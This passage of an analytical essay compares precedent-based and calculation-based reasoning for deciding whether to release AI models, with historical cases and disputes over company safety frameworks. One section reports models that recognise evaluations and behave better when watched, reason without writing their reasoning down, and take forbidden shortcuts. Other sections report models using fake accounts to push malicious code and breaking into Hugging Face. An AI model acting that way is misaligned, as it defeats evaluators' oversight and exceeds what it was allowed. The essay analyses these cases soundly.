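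This formula somewhat favors speculation, because it measures the other analyst's error against the speculators' own estimate, which nobody has checked against a real event. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes in the estimated losses but assume that these mistakes average out to zero.

There is some reason to expect people to overestimate the probability of detailed scenarios, because each added detail makes a story less likely but often more convincing. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The combination cannot be more likely than the break alone, yet the second group gave it about three times the probability (0.47% against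 0.14%). Underwriters may be less prone to this error because they price such scenarios professionally, but nobody has tested this for AI.

Carpenter and colleagues admit that people tend to imagine catastrophes similar to ones they already know. They also worry that an AI system with aims of its own could learn which attacks people had prepared for and choose a different one. To guard against this, Carpenter and colleagues would keep some stories secret. People who have assessed 50 stories may also become too confident that they have thought of everything.

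### Forecasts where the answers arrive

Researchers have compared methods of judgement in fields where they can later check who was right. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007), by Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, tested the use of analogies. Experts read disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, and were asked which of several decisions the parties had made. Those who used only their own judgement were right 32% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing.

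Other experts listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each one was, and said which decision each one implied. The researchers used the decision from the most similar conflict as the forecast. These forecasts were right 46% of the time. Forecasts from experts who thought of at least two similar conflicts and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time.

A company choosing between Model A and the biology model as its precedent could easily list and rate analogies, which would stop an executive from mentioning only one of the two. But the experts in the study chose from a short list that included the right answer. The group that did best had personal experience of something similar, which nobody has with a new capability. The experts in that group may also have been better forecasters to begin with.

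In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared predictions by doctors, psychologists and others with those of a formula or statistical table, on things like a patient's diagnosis or a student's grades. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in between a third and a half of the studies, depending on the measure, and people were clearly better in 6% to 16%. In most of the rest, they did about equally well.

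The formulas in the meta-analysis mostly came from past cases. A statistician would take hundreds of earlier patients, see which features went with which outcomes, and apply the result to the next patient. So the meta-analysis favours combining information by a fixed rule over combining it in your head, and it supports Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula about as much as it supports expected value.

Research comparing expert judgment with statistical formulas also offers little guidance on novelty. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who started this debate in 1954, gave the example of a formula that assigns a 90% probability to a professor going to the cinema tonight. If you know that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. A model with a new capability is a similar exception, but people tend to see exceptions too often. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in 1989 that experts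 who were free to overrule a formula usually did worse than the formula alone.

A company with few cases could use a simpler formula. In 1979 Dawes showed that adding up a few relevant measures with equal weights often predicts better than an expert does. For Model B, these might include how far novices get through a laboratory protocol with its help and how long skilled attackers take to get past its filters. Someone still has to know which measures matter, which is difficult when the kind of harm is new.

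### Gene therapy, one trial at a time

The US Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee is probably the closest thing to a real trial of case-by-case review for a new and frightening technology. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) set it up in 1974, when scientists had learned to move genes between species but did not know whether the results might be dangerous. NIH's first guidelines, in 1976, banned some experiments and allowed others only in special laboratories. As researchers gained experience without accidents, NIH relaxed the guidelines, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed the committee's approval.

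The committee then turned to gene therapy and discussed each proposed trial in public. The first began in 1990, on a four-year-old girl with a failing immune system. NIH removed the committee's power to approve trials in 1997, though the committee kept discussing trials that raised new issues. From 2016 it normally reviewed only trials with an unfamiliar element, such as a way of delivering genes that nobody had tried in people. NIH ended these reviews in 2019.

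The committee therefore spent less time on familiar cases and saved its attention for new ones, which is roughly what an AI regulator with a small staff would want. But in 1995 the committee approved a trial in which Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died of a massive immune reaction in 1999.

A few years later, gene therapy produced a clear example of a misleading safety record. Some treatments used a virus to insert a gene into a patient's cells, and scientists had long known that the gene might land in the wrong place and cause cancer. They thought this unlikely, partly because hundreds of people had received such treatments without it happening. Then doctors in Paris and London treated 20 boys with a severe immune disorder. The treatment worked for most of them, but within a few years five had developed leukaemia, and one of them died. This treatment had reached the cells that make blood much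 more effectively than earlier ones, so the earlier patients' safety record was a poor guide to its risk. After the first leukaemias appeared, US regulators halted more than two dozen similar trials.

In this case, everyone had listed the outcome but misjudged its probability. A calculation based on the earlier patients would have produced the same error.

Learning from cases was tolerable in gene therapy because each trial involved a few patients, whose families had consented, and doctors could stop when something went wrong. A company can get some of these advantages by giving a model to vetted laboratories first. It gets none of them if it publishes the model's weights, because it cannot take the weights back. Releases are also much less frequent than gene therapy trials, so the company would learn more slowly.

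### Precedents instead of rules

A few experiments have given people and AI systems past decisions to follow instead of written rules. In *Case Law Grounding* (2025; preprint 2023), Chen and Zhang tested this on two tasks: deciding whether to keep or remove Reddit comments, and rating how toxic social media posts were. They recruited 95 people from three Reddit communities and two groups with different experiences of online abuse.

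Some participants saw the written guidelines for the task. Others saw the 15 past cases most similar to the new one and marked which were good precedents, and the researchers derived the decision from those. A decision counted as correct if it matched the community or group's own. In four of the five groups, decisions based on precedents were 16 to 23 percentage points more accurate than those based on guidelines. Language models doing the same tasks were 21 to 33 points more accurate with precedents in those four groups. Precedents made no clear difference in the fifth, a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, possibly because its moderators are fairly lenient.

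The precedents helped only when they were binding, except, oddly, on that forum. Elsewhere, participants who looked at the past cases and then made up their own minds did no better than those with rules. This fits the finding that experts do worse when they can overrule a formula.

The result is only partly encouraging for frontier AI. Chen and Zhang drew their new comments and their precedents at random from the same collection, so a new comment usually closely resembled some of the precedents. Even so, when they retrieved very few precedents, sometimes none of them gave the right answer. A company with a dozen releases is in that position most of the time. The right answer in their study was also a community's opinion, whereas an attacker's success with Model B does not depend on anyone's opinion.

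Feng and colleagues propose a way to collect cases before they happen. They used a language model to vary their 33 legal-advice cases along each feature the experts had identified, so that a question about an online game might become one about a game whose advertisers also collect data. Members of the public would judge the answers and correct variations that made no sense. The proposal does not compare cases with rules. A company could use the method to work out in advance what it would do with a model that had, say, Model B's knowledge and weaker filters. But the variations only recombine features that somebody has already noticed, so they won't include a dangerous feature that nobody has noticed.

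### When models recognise a test

Both methods depend on tests. Case-based reasoning uses them to decide which earlier model a new one resembles, and decision theory uses them to estimate probabilities. Test results can leave a company unsure, as in Anthropic's zone of ambiguity, and tests can also fail because the model detects that it is being tested.

AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that people are finding it harder to oversee what models do. In the full paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some of the changes came faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

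Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the test. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model would misuse stolen passwords. Its test catches such a model nine times out of ten and never flags a safe one. If the model passes, the 10% falls to about 1%. Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test 96% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. It will pass 96.4% of the time, so a pass lowers the 10% only to 9.7%. Thirty passes would lower it to about 4%, assuming the model's chance of recognising the test is independent each time. If the same clue reveals the test in every run, the other 29 passes add almost no evidence.

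This is a worst case, because a model may consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is, or without changing what it does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests with how they behaved in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and true and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

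That finding may not hold for the next model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 took a forbidden shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%. The work took a few days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it made peralice's own post from four days earlier, on models that keep cheating in obvious tests, out of date. Someone who had used the older models as a precedent would have been wrong about Fable 5.2.

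*EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model that suspects a test might behave well because it thinks someone is checking, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. By Anthropic's measure, awareness of a test shaped the model's behaviour in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) cites these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the behaviour got better or worse.

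Bad behaviour in a test is still good evidence. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, for poor reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as an important sign of a problem, even when the model seems to think nothing is real. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because it could result from either better training or the model recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better in this kind of test.

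Reading a model's written reasoning helps less than it used to. GPT-6 Astra can now solve, without writing anything down, problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技. For earlier models the figure was at most about six minutes. Such a model could recognise a test without mentioning it, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model's silence about being tested does not prove it hasn't noticed. The report compares how often its model mentions tests in safety evaluations and in ordinary use, which at least reveals tests that look obviously artificial. One outside evaluator refused to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model recognised tests too often, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts.

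Records of real use are less affected by this problem, since most of what a model does in real use isn't a test. This counts in favour of reasoning from cases, because a company with eight months of records on Model A knows something it couldn't learn from any test of Model B. But those records describe A, and the company has only tests of B until it lets somebody use B.

### Which method for which kind of novelty?

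Case-based reasoning works fairly well when a new model does more of what an earlier one did. If Model B helps novices more than Model A does, the company can ask how much worse A's known failures would be if users got a bit further. Explicit decision theory works too, though its figures will come mostly from the same record of past failures. The danger is that a large jump in capability may be mistaken for a small step. For example, someone who had watched models' unwritten reasoning grow to six minutes might not have planned for 40.

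Calculation works better than reasoning from cases when a model combines abilities that earlier models had separately. Suppose an attack requires a workable plan and successful laboratory work, and an attacker without AI has a 1% chance of each. The chance of both is 1 in 10,000. If one model raises the chance of a workable plan to 10%, and another raises only the chance of successful laboratory work to 10%, each model raises the chance of both to 1 in 1,000. A model with both abilities raises it to 1 in 100. Someone reasoning from cases could correctly say that both earlier models were acceptable, add their two small risks, and expect about 1 in 500. The multiplication assumes that the two steps are independent, but even a rough calculation shows a danger from the combination that was not present in either earlier case.

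Neither method can be used to estimate how likely a new kind of harm is. Case-based reasoning at least lets people see when a model has little similarity to anything in the record, and a company could decide to stop citing precedents below some level of similarity. A decision table gives no such sign when a column is missing. But low similarity is a useful warning only if the company compares the right features, and the doctors who treated the 20 boys had good reason to think their case was familiar.

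Before anyone has identified a new harm, a company can limit the damage from its first mistake by releasing the model to a few users whose access it can revoke and watching what happens. It can also pay outsiders to write scenarios of what might go wrong. Once someone has identified the harm, calculation becomes useful again, because even rough figures show whether the harm is worth spending money to prevent.

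## How can reasoning from cases be bent toward a wanted answer?

The doctors who treated the 20 boys with gene therapy made an honest mistake about which earlier patients resembled them. Someone who wants a particular verdict can make the same kind of mistake without noticing. Reasoning from cases leaves people to choose which precedent to use, how generally to describe it, which differences count, and what baseline to use for the new case. Here is how two people at the company might make those choices for Model B.

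| Choice | Someone who wants to release B | Someone who wants to restrict B |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Model A, on sale for eight months with no known harm | The biology model that only vetted laboratories could use |
| Description | A earned its release as "a general assistant with filters" | The biology model was "a model that gives novices laboratory skill" |
| Differences that count | B is better at medical research | B got novices further than A did |
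| Baseline | Models already on sale | The tools a novice had in 2021 |

Nothing in the table is false, so either person could defend every choice with a straight face.

Critics can catch a slanted description more easily than an omitted case. Anyone who reads the release memo can see how its author described Model A and object to it. But they can't tell from the memo which cases the author left out, such as the older model that the company withdrew. Outsiders who want to check an argument from precedent should therefore ask for the full list of past decisions.

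### Pascal's complaint

The mathematician Blaise Pascal made the classic attack on casuistry in the *Provincial Letters*, 18 anonymous pamphlets from 1656 and 1657. He was defending the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement, against the Jesuits. He accused Jesuit confessors of excusing almost anything to keep influential people in the church. In several letters, a friendly Jesuit quotes his order's authors to explain how to evade one commandment after another.

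The church forbade duels, for example, but a casuist could argue that a gentleman who had been challenged was free to walk to the appointed field, since walking is not wrong, and to defend himself if attacked there. The casuist has redescribed the duel as a walk followed by self-defence, which puts it in a different family of cases. Pascal also mocked the rules that a single serious author could make an opinion "probable" and that a confessor had to accept a probable opinion even if he thought the opposite more likely. There were so many authors that a penitent who kept looking could usually find one who allowed what he wanted to do.

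Jonsen and Toulmin reply that Pascal attacked the abuse of casuistry, not the method. He collected the laxest opinions he could find, and other casuists had rejected many of them. Pascal's joke about the duel also supports their view, because it works only if readers see at once that a duel by appointment is still a duel, and casuists rely on that kind of recognition.

This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't address Pascal's point that confessors had a reason to please the people they judged. Pope Innocent XI eventually condemned 65 lax propositions in 1679, more than 20 years after the *Letters*. A company deciding about its own model has an even stronger reason to be lenient, and usually there is no higher authority to step in.

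### Does professional training help?

In 2007, Eileen Braman and Thomas Nelson tested whether people's political views affect which precedents they see as similar to a dispute. In two experiments, one with undergraduates and one with law students, participants read about a discrimination dispute and rated how similar earlier cases were to it. The earlier cases differed in how similar they really were and in which side had won.

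People, including the law students, tended to judge an earlier case as more similar when its result supported the side they favoured. They did this mainly when the similarity was moderate, and much less when the precedent was obviously close or obviously remote. Model B resembles both A and the biology model, so it is the kind of in-between case where you would expect this bias.

Dan Kahan and colleagues got a more encouraging result in a 2016 study of 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Participants had to interpret ambiguous laws, including in one problem where they decided whether people who had left water containers in a desert were guilty of littering. The containers were meant for illegal immigrants in one version but not in the other, a difference that should not affect what "littering" means.

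Members of the public gave answers that followed their cultural values, and the law students did only modestly better. The judges' and lawyers' answers did not follow their values. But on climate change and marijuana, the judges were divided by their values much as the public was. Long practice in a profession therefore seems to protect people's judgement on that profession's own questions, while a year or two in law school protects it much less.

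Kahan's study is limited evidence about AI companies. The judges in it were interpreting statutes rather than choosing among precedents, and they had nothing to gain from either answer. They also belonged to an old profession in which people give written reasons and higher courts correct mistakes. Someone who assesses dangerous AI models has at most a few years of practice and may own shares in the company.

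Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. He may be right, but people under that kind of pressure can't easily judge whether it has distorted their decisions.

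### Korea or Dien Bien Phu?

People can also choose a misleading precedent without wanting the result it supports. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used declassified records and interviews to study how President Johnson's advisers decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. Most of them reasoned from Korea, where American troops had pushed back a communist invasion. George Ball, a senior State Department official, reasoned from Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954. Each side drew on what it knew, as Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, had worked on the Korean War as an official, and Ball had been a lawyer for French clients.

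Ball pointed out that the United Nations had backed the war in Korea, that South Korea had a stable government, and that the enemy there had openly crossed a border. His colleagues weren't persuaded. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote a memo explaining how the United States in 1965 differed from France in 1954. Both men were distinguishing a precedent, as a court does, and both found real differences, but they had no agreed way to show whose differences mattered more.

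Khong argues that analogies shaped what Johnson's advisers decided and weren't just used to sell the decision. The advisers used the same analogies in private, and Korea explains details of what they chose. China had entered the Korean War after American troops advanced deep into the north. The advisers preferred a gradual build-up in Vietnam to the heavier attacks that some generals wanted, which would make sense if they feared provoking China again. Khong can't show what they would have done if the Korean War had never happened. But his account suggests that removing people with a stake in the outcome wouldn't be enough to keep analogies from skewing a decision. An executive who ran the launch of Model A will probably think of Model A first, even if they would be happy to restrict Model B.

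### When damage becomes normal

A sequence of precedents can lead to a bad decision even if each comparison is reasonable. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch because hot gas had escaped through a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. All seven people on board died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed the history of the decision to launch in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

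The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the seals at all. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas ate about 0.05 inches into one of them. Engineers tested seals with nearly twice that much cut away, found that they still worked, and accepted the damage. When more seals came back damaged, the engineers compared the new damage with the damage they had already accepted. In 1985 gas got past a main seal and damaged the backup behind it, and the shuttles kept flying.

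Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. By her account, the engineers and managers followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. They treated each safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable, and that level of damage then became the standard for judging the next flight.

On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer argued against flying in unusually cold weather, and their managers overruled them. The discussion compared only the flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear link with temperature because some had launched on warm days. NASA also had records of the flights without damage, but nobody had included them in the comparison. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added them and found that seals had been damaged on three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above and on all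 four colder launches.

The same drift could happen with AI models. Suppose a company releases ten models in a row, each of which it judges to be "only" 1.3 times as risky as the last. The tenth is then riskier than the starting model by a factor of:

1.3¹⁰ = about 14

If the starting model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the tenth release has a chance of about 1 in 725. The ten releases together carry a risk of about 0.55%, compared with 0.1% if the risk had stayed at the starting level.

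| Risk of each model compared with the last | Risk of the tenth compared with the starting model | First model more than twice as risky as the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 2.6 times | The eighth |
| 1.3 times | 14 times | The third |
| 1.5 times | 58 times | The second |

The company might not notice that it had taken any steps, because Model B's testers could not detect even a doubling of the risk, let alone a 30% increase.

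Comparing every model with the starting one would expose the drift much sooner. A company that refused to exceed twice the original risk would stop at the third model, if it could measure the risk. The European Code's exemption for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" also blocks this drift in principle, because a model 1.3 times as risky as its predecessor doesn't qualify. But a fixed comparison becomes less informative as the world changes. If every novice can already get B's advice from a free model, comparing B with the tools of 2021 overstates what the company can prevent by withholding B.

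### Compared with what?

The best argument for marginal risk is that a company controls only its own release, so it makes sense to ask what difference that release would make. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), calls marginal risk a generally sensible approach that is easier to measure than total risk. Other industries use it too. European transport regulators, for instance, require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

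A developer can make a model look safer by changing the baseline it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper by Jide Alaga and Michael Chen, separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers are inconsistent about saying which one they use. With a post-AI baseline, every model can look like a small and safe step while the total risk becomes unacceptable. As with the shuttle's damaged seals, risks accepted earlier become the standard for accepting new ones, but here a company can also rely on risks its competitors have taken.

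Williams and colleagues found that, by October 2025, at least six companies' frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Meta's version, perhaps the oddest, counted a model as "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Taken literally, this means that if two companies each have a model that could enable the same attack, neither model is critical.

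A discussion under the forum post *Marginal Risk is BS* includes a more extreme example. Suppose each of three developers has an 80% chance of building superintelligence, which would cause disaster 90% of the time. The chance of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so each developer can truthfully say that its own project adds only about three percentage points. If all three could agree to stop, the relevant difference would be the whole 89.3 points, so the right baseline depends partly on whether an agreement is possible.

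Even when a company has no hope of an agreement, the argument from rivals needs more evidence than it seems to. Take the first example of Model B, in which release cost 10 expected lives and saved 30, while restriction cost one and saved 25. Now suppose a rival sells an equally helpful model, and a share s of B's would-be attackers would simply use that one if they couldn't use B. Only the remaining attackers count against B, so release is better than restriction if:

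30 − 10 × (1 − s) > 25 − (1 − s), or s > about 44%

Nobody knows the value of s. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not realise that the rival's model can help them, or may find it harder to use. Attackers might also combine two models with different strengths, in which case releasing B would add risk even if every attacker already had the rival's model. For accidents, such as bad medical advice, the harm probably grows with the number of users, regardless of what rivals offer.

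The company would also have to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work. Companies find this difficult even for their own models, and an executive who wants to release B has a reason to overrate the rival's abilities and underrate its safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

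OpenAI has a partial safeguard against a race to the bottom. If it relaxes its requirements because of a rival, it promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and to share information that supports this claim. Anthropic requires extra approvals for such arguments. These rules make the choice of baseline easier to see, but a company could still gradually weaken its safeguards as its worst competitor does, keeping them only slightly stronger. Publishing two comparisons every time, one against the tools of a fixed year and one against those available now, would protect better. People could then debate which comparison should decide the matter, and the fixed-year one would show how far the total had moved.

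### Was Deep Think a new model?

The main issue in a February 2026 dispute about Google was how to describe a product. On 12 February Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends much more computing power on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google published no new safety results with the update. According to Gallagher, Google's framework calls for fresh evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

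Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that asked Google about this. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. When asked again, Google added that it had run more safety evaluations and that these had supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the update, and Gallagher concluded that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Google, after correcting its first statement, held that the capability increase did not technically trigger the framework's requirements, but that it had run extra tests and would share them.

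Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) then gave the results of a full evaluation, run mostly in Deep Think mode, which found that the model had reached none of Google's Critical Capability Levels. On hacking, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once testers accounted for its higher running costs. So the product was probably no more dangerous than Google had thought, but users had it for a week before Google published the evidence.

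The model card also explains when Google can reuse old tests. If a model stays below an early-warning level (the alert threshold), the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the dangerous level. A "significant capability jump" triggers new tests sooner. This use of precedent includes a safety margin and is a reasonable way to avoid testing every minor update. But Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold for hacking, so the margin in that area was partly used up before the Deep Think update.

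Google's own past decisions also favoured a separate assessment. In August 2025 it fully evaluated an earlier Deep Think because of "exceptional differences" from Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). The evaluation found that the model had enough technical knowledge about some chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats to reach an alert threshold, and Google added safeguards before releasing it. In 2026, the previous Deep Think update was at least as natural a precedent as the previous Gemini 3 Pro testing, and following it would have meant publishing a full evaluation at launch.

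Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, made a serious counterargument while people still thought that the update was only a new mode of the old model. He argued that critics were missing the real problem, which was that a model's abilities depend on how much computing power someone uses to run it. Outsiders could already build a system around Gemini that used even more than Deep Think did. On this view, companies should test a model with a lot of computing power from the start, and then a new mode that only uses more computing power would need no new assessment. That would leave much less room to argue about whether a mode is a model. It wouldn't have helped here if, as Gallagher concluded, the underlying model had changed too.

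### What did OpenAI's framework mean?

The same month, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about when a rule applied. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" for hacking under its Preparedness Framework. The framework's list of safeguards for such a model includes protection against misalignment when the company uses it internally on a large scale. The list adds no other condition. But in the neighbouring column, which explains the risk, OpenAI writes that a model could get round the company's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

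OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and could suggest that every model rated High for hacking needs these safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and that it would make this clearer in future versions. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability, but admitted that it lacked robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies.

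The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. A spokesperson said proxy tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model did not show long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". California's Attorney General would not say whether the state was investigating.

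OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule fairly well. A model that can hack but can't work alone for long is less likely to escape its controls, and elsewhere the framework links long-range autonomy to the same kind of safeguard. The critics' reading fits the text better, because the autonomy condition is missing from where a reader would look for it. Lawyers often argue about purpose and wording, but a court doesn't normally let one side settle the question by announcing what it meant in the same document that relies on the answer.

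OpenAI also handled uncertainty about hacking and long-range autonomy in opposite ways. It treated the model as High for hacking because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it, although its tests for autonomy were weak. If OpenAI had used the cautious default for both, the safeguards would have applied even on its own reading of the rule.

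xAI gave a simpler example of adding a condition after the fact. Its 2025 framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. That is a real difference from a general chatbot. But a coding model often acts on its own, which arguably makes dishonesty more dangerous.

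The OpenAI argument came up again in July, after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said this plainly showed long-range autonomy. He also thought that, on a plain reading, they had reached the "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. But he saw how OpenAI could dispute this, because the level's definition refers to unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used in the break-in might not have been severe enough.

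OpenAI did not directly answer when asked whether the models were Critical, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI described the break-in and its early evidence that Astra might be Critical as separate developments. It did not say whether the models in the July incident were Critical. Until it does, the most relevant precedent for the next such incident has no recorded decision on that question.

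## How can calculations be bent toward a wanted answer?

An executive who wants to release Model B but can't find a precedent that supports it may still be able to find an estimate that does, because an expected-value calculation doesn't determine its own inputs. In the first expected-value example, release saved 30 lives a year through medical research and led to 10 expected deaths from attacks, a net gain of 20 lives. Restriction saved 25 and led to one expected death, a net gain of 24, so it was the better option.

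The executive could change the result by counting the medical benefits over five years, because research takes time to produce results, and the risk over only one, because defences will improve. Release then saves a net 150 − 10 = 140 lives and restriction 125 − 1 = 124. With both counted over five years, restriction comes out ahead again, by 120 to 100. Which outcomes are counted matters as much. If sales of B would pay for safety research that saves another five lives a year, release comes out ahead by 25 to 24, even with everything counted over one year.

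Governments also choose whose welfare to count. For years, US agencies used an official estimate of the damage done by an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. For emissions in 2020, the estimate was about $50 under President Obama. The first Trump administration cut it to about $7, mainly by counting only damage inside the United States, and to about $1 when it also applied a higher discount rate, which gives less weight to the future. Neither change came from a discovery about the climate. Whose welfare is counted can matter even more for AI. Including future generations lowered the acceptable risk in Bostrom's model from 97% to 1.3%.

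The executive can also choose the probabilities and the decision rule. Halving one probability made release the best option for B, and in the later table expected value, maximin and minimax regret each gave a different best option.

Finally, someone has to decide when to stop revising the model. An analyst who gets an unwelcome answer will probably look for mistakes and find some, but may leave similar mistakes in place after a welcome one. In 2011 the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated researchers who could make four choices after seeing their data, such as whether to add participants or drop a group. When there was no real effect, the simulated researchers still found one 61% of the time, instead of the 5% expected from their statistical test.

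Analysts can also reach different answers without wanting a particular one. In a 2018 study, 29 teams used the same football records to test whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. So a large gap between two estimates doesn't by itself show that anyone was biased.

### Two estimates for one kind of virus

A dispute about bird flu came fairly close to testing how two groups with opposite stakes would judge the same evidence. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 virus to spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Supporters of these "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a microbe a new ability, hoped to learn which natural strains were dangerous, while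 critics feared that an altered virus would escape.

In January 2012, the two lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day pause, which lasted about a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In 2014, US government laboratories disclosed several accidents, including one with H5N1. That October, the US health department paused new funding for experiments of this kind on flu and some other viruses and asked an advisory board what to do, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

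Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, had already argued that even a moderate research programme posed substantial risks. Ten laboratories working for ten years would have nearly a 20% chance of infecting at least one worker. In December 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, took the calculation further in the journal *mBio*:

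chance of a pandemic = chance that a worker is infected × chance that the infection spreads widely

The estimated chance of an accidental infection was 0.2% for each year that one laboratory did the work, based on records of US high-containment laboratories. The estimated chance that such an infection would start a pandemic was between 5% and 60%, based on models of how flu spreads. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.01% to 0.1%, or one pandemic in every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years. A pandemic might kill between about 20 million and 1.4 billion people, depending mostly on how deadly the altered virus was. The expected toll was therefore between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

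Fouchier replied in the same journal in early 2015. By his calculation, research like his would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range was at least three million times higher.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Which laboratory? | A typical US high-containment laboratory | His own in Rotterdam |
| Where does the chance of infection come from? | Past infections of laboratory workers | Past infections, reduced for his laboratory's extra protections |
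| What happens after an infection? | A 5% to 60% chance of wide spread | Vaccination, antiviral drugs and quarantine make spread much less likely |
| How often would a pandemic start? | Once in 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years | Less than once in 33 billion years |

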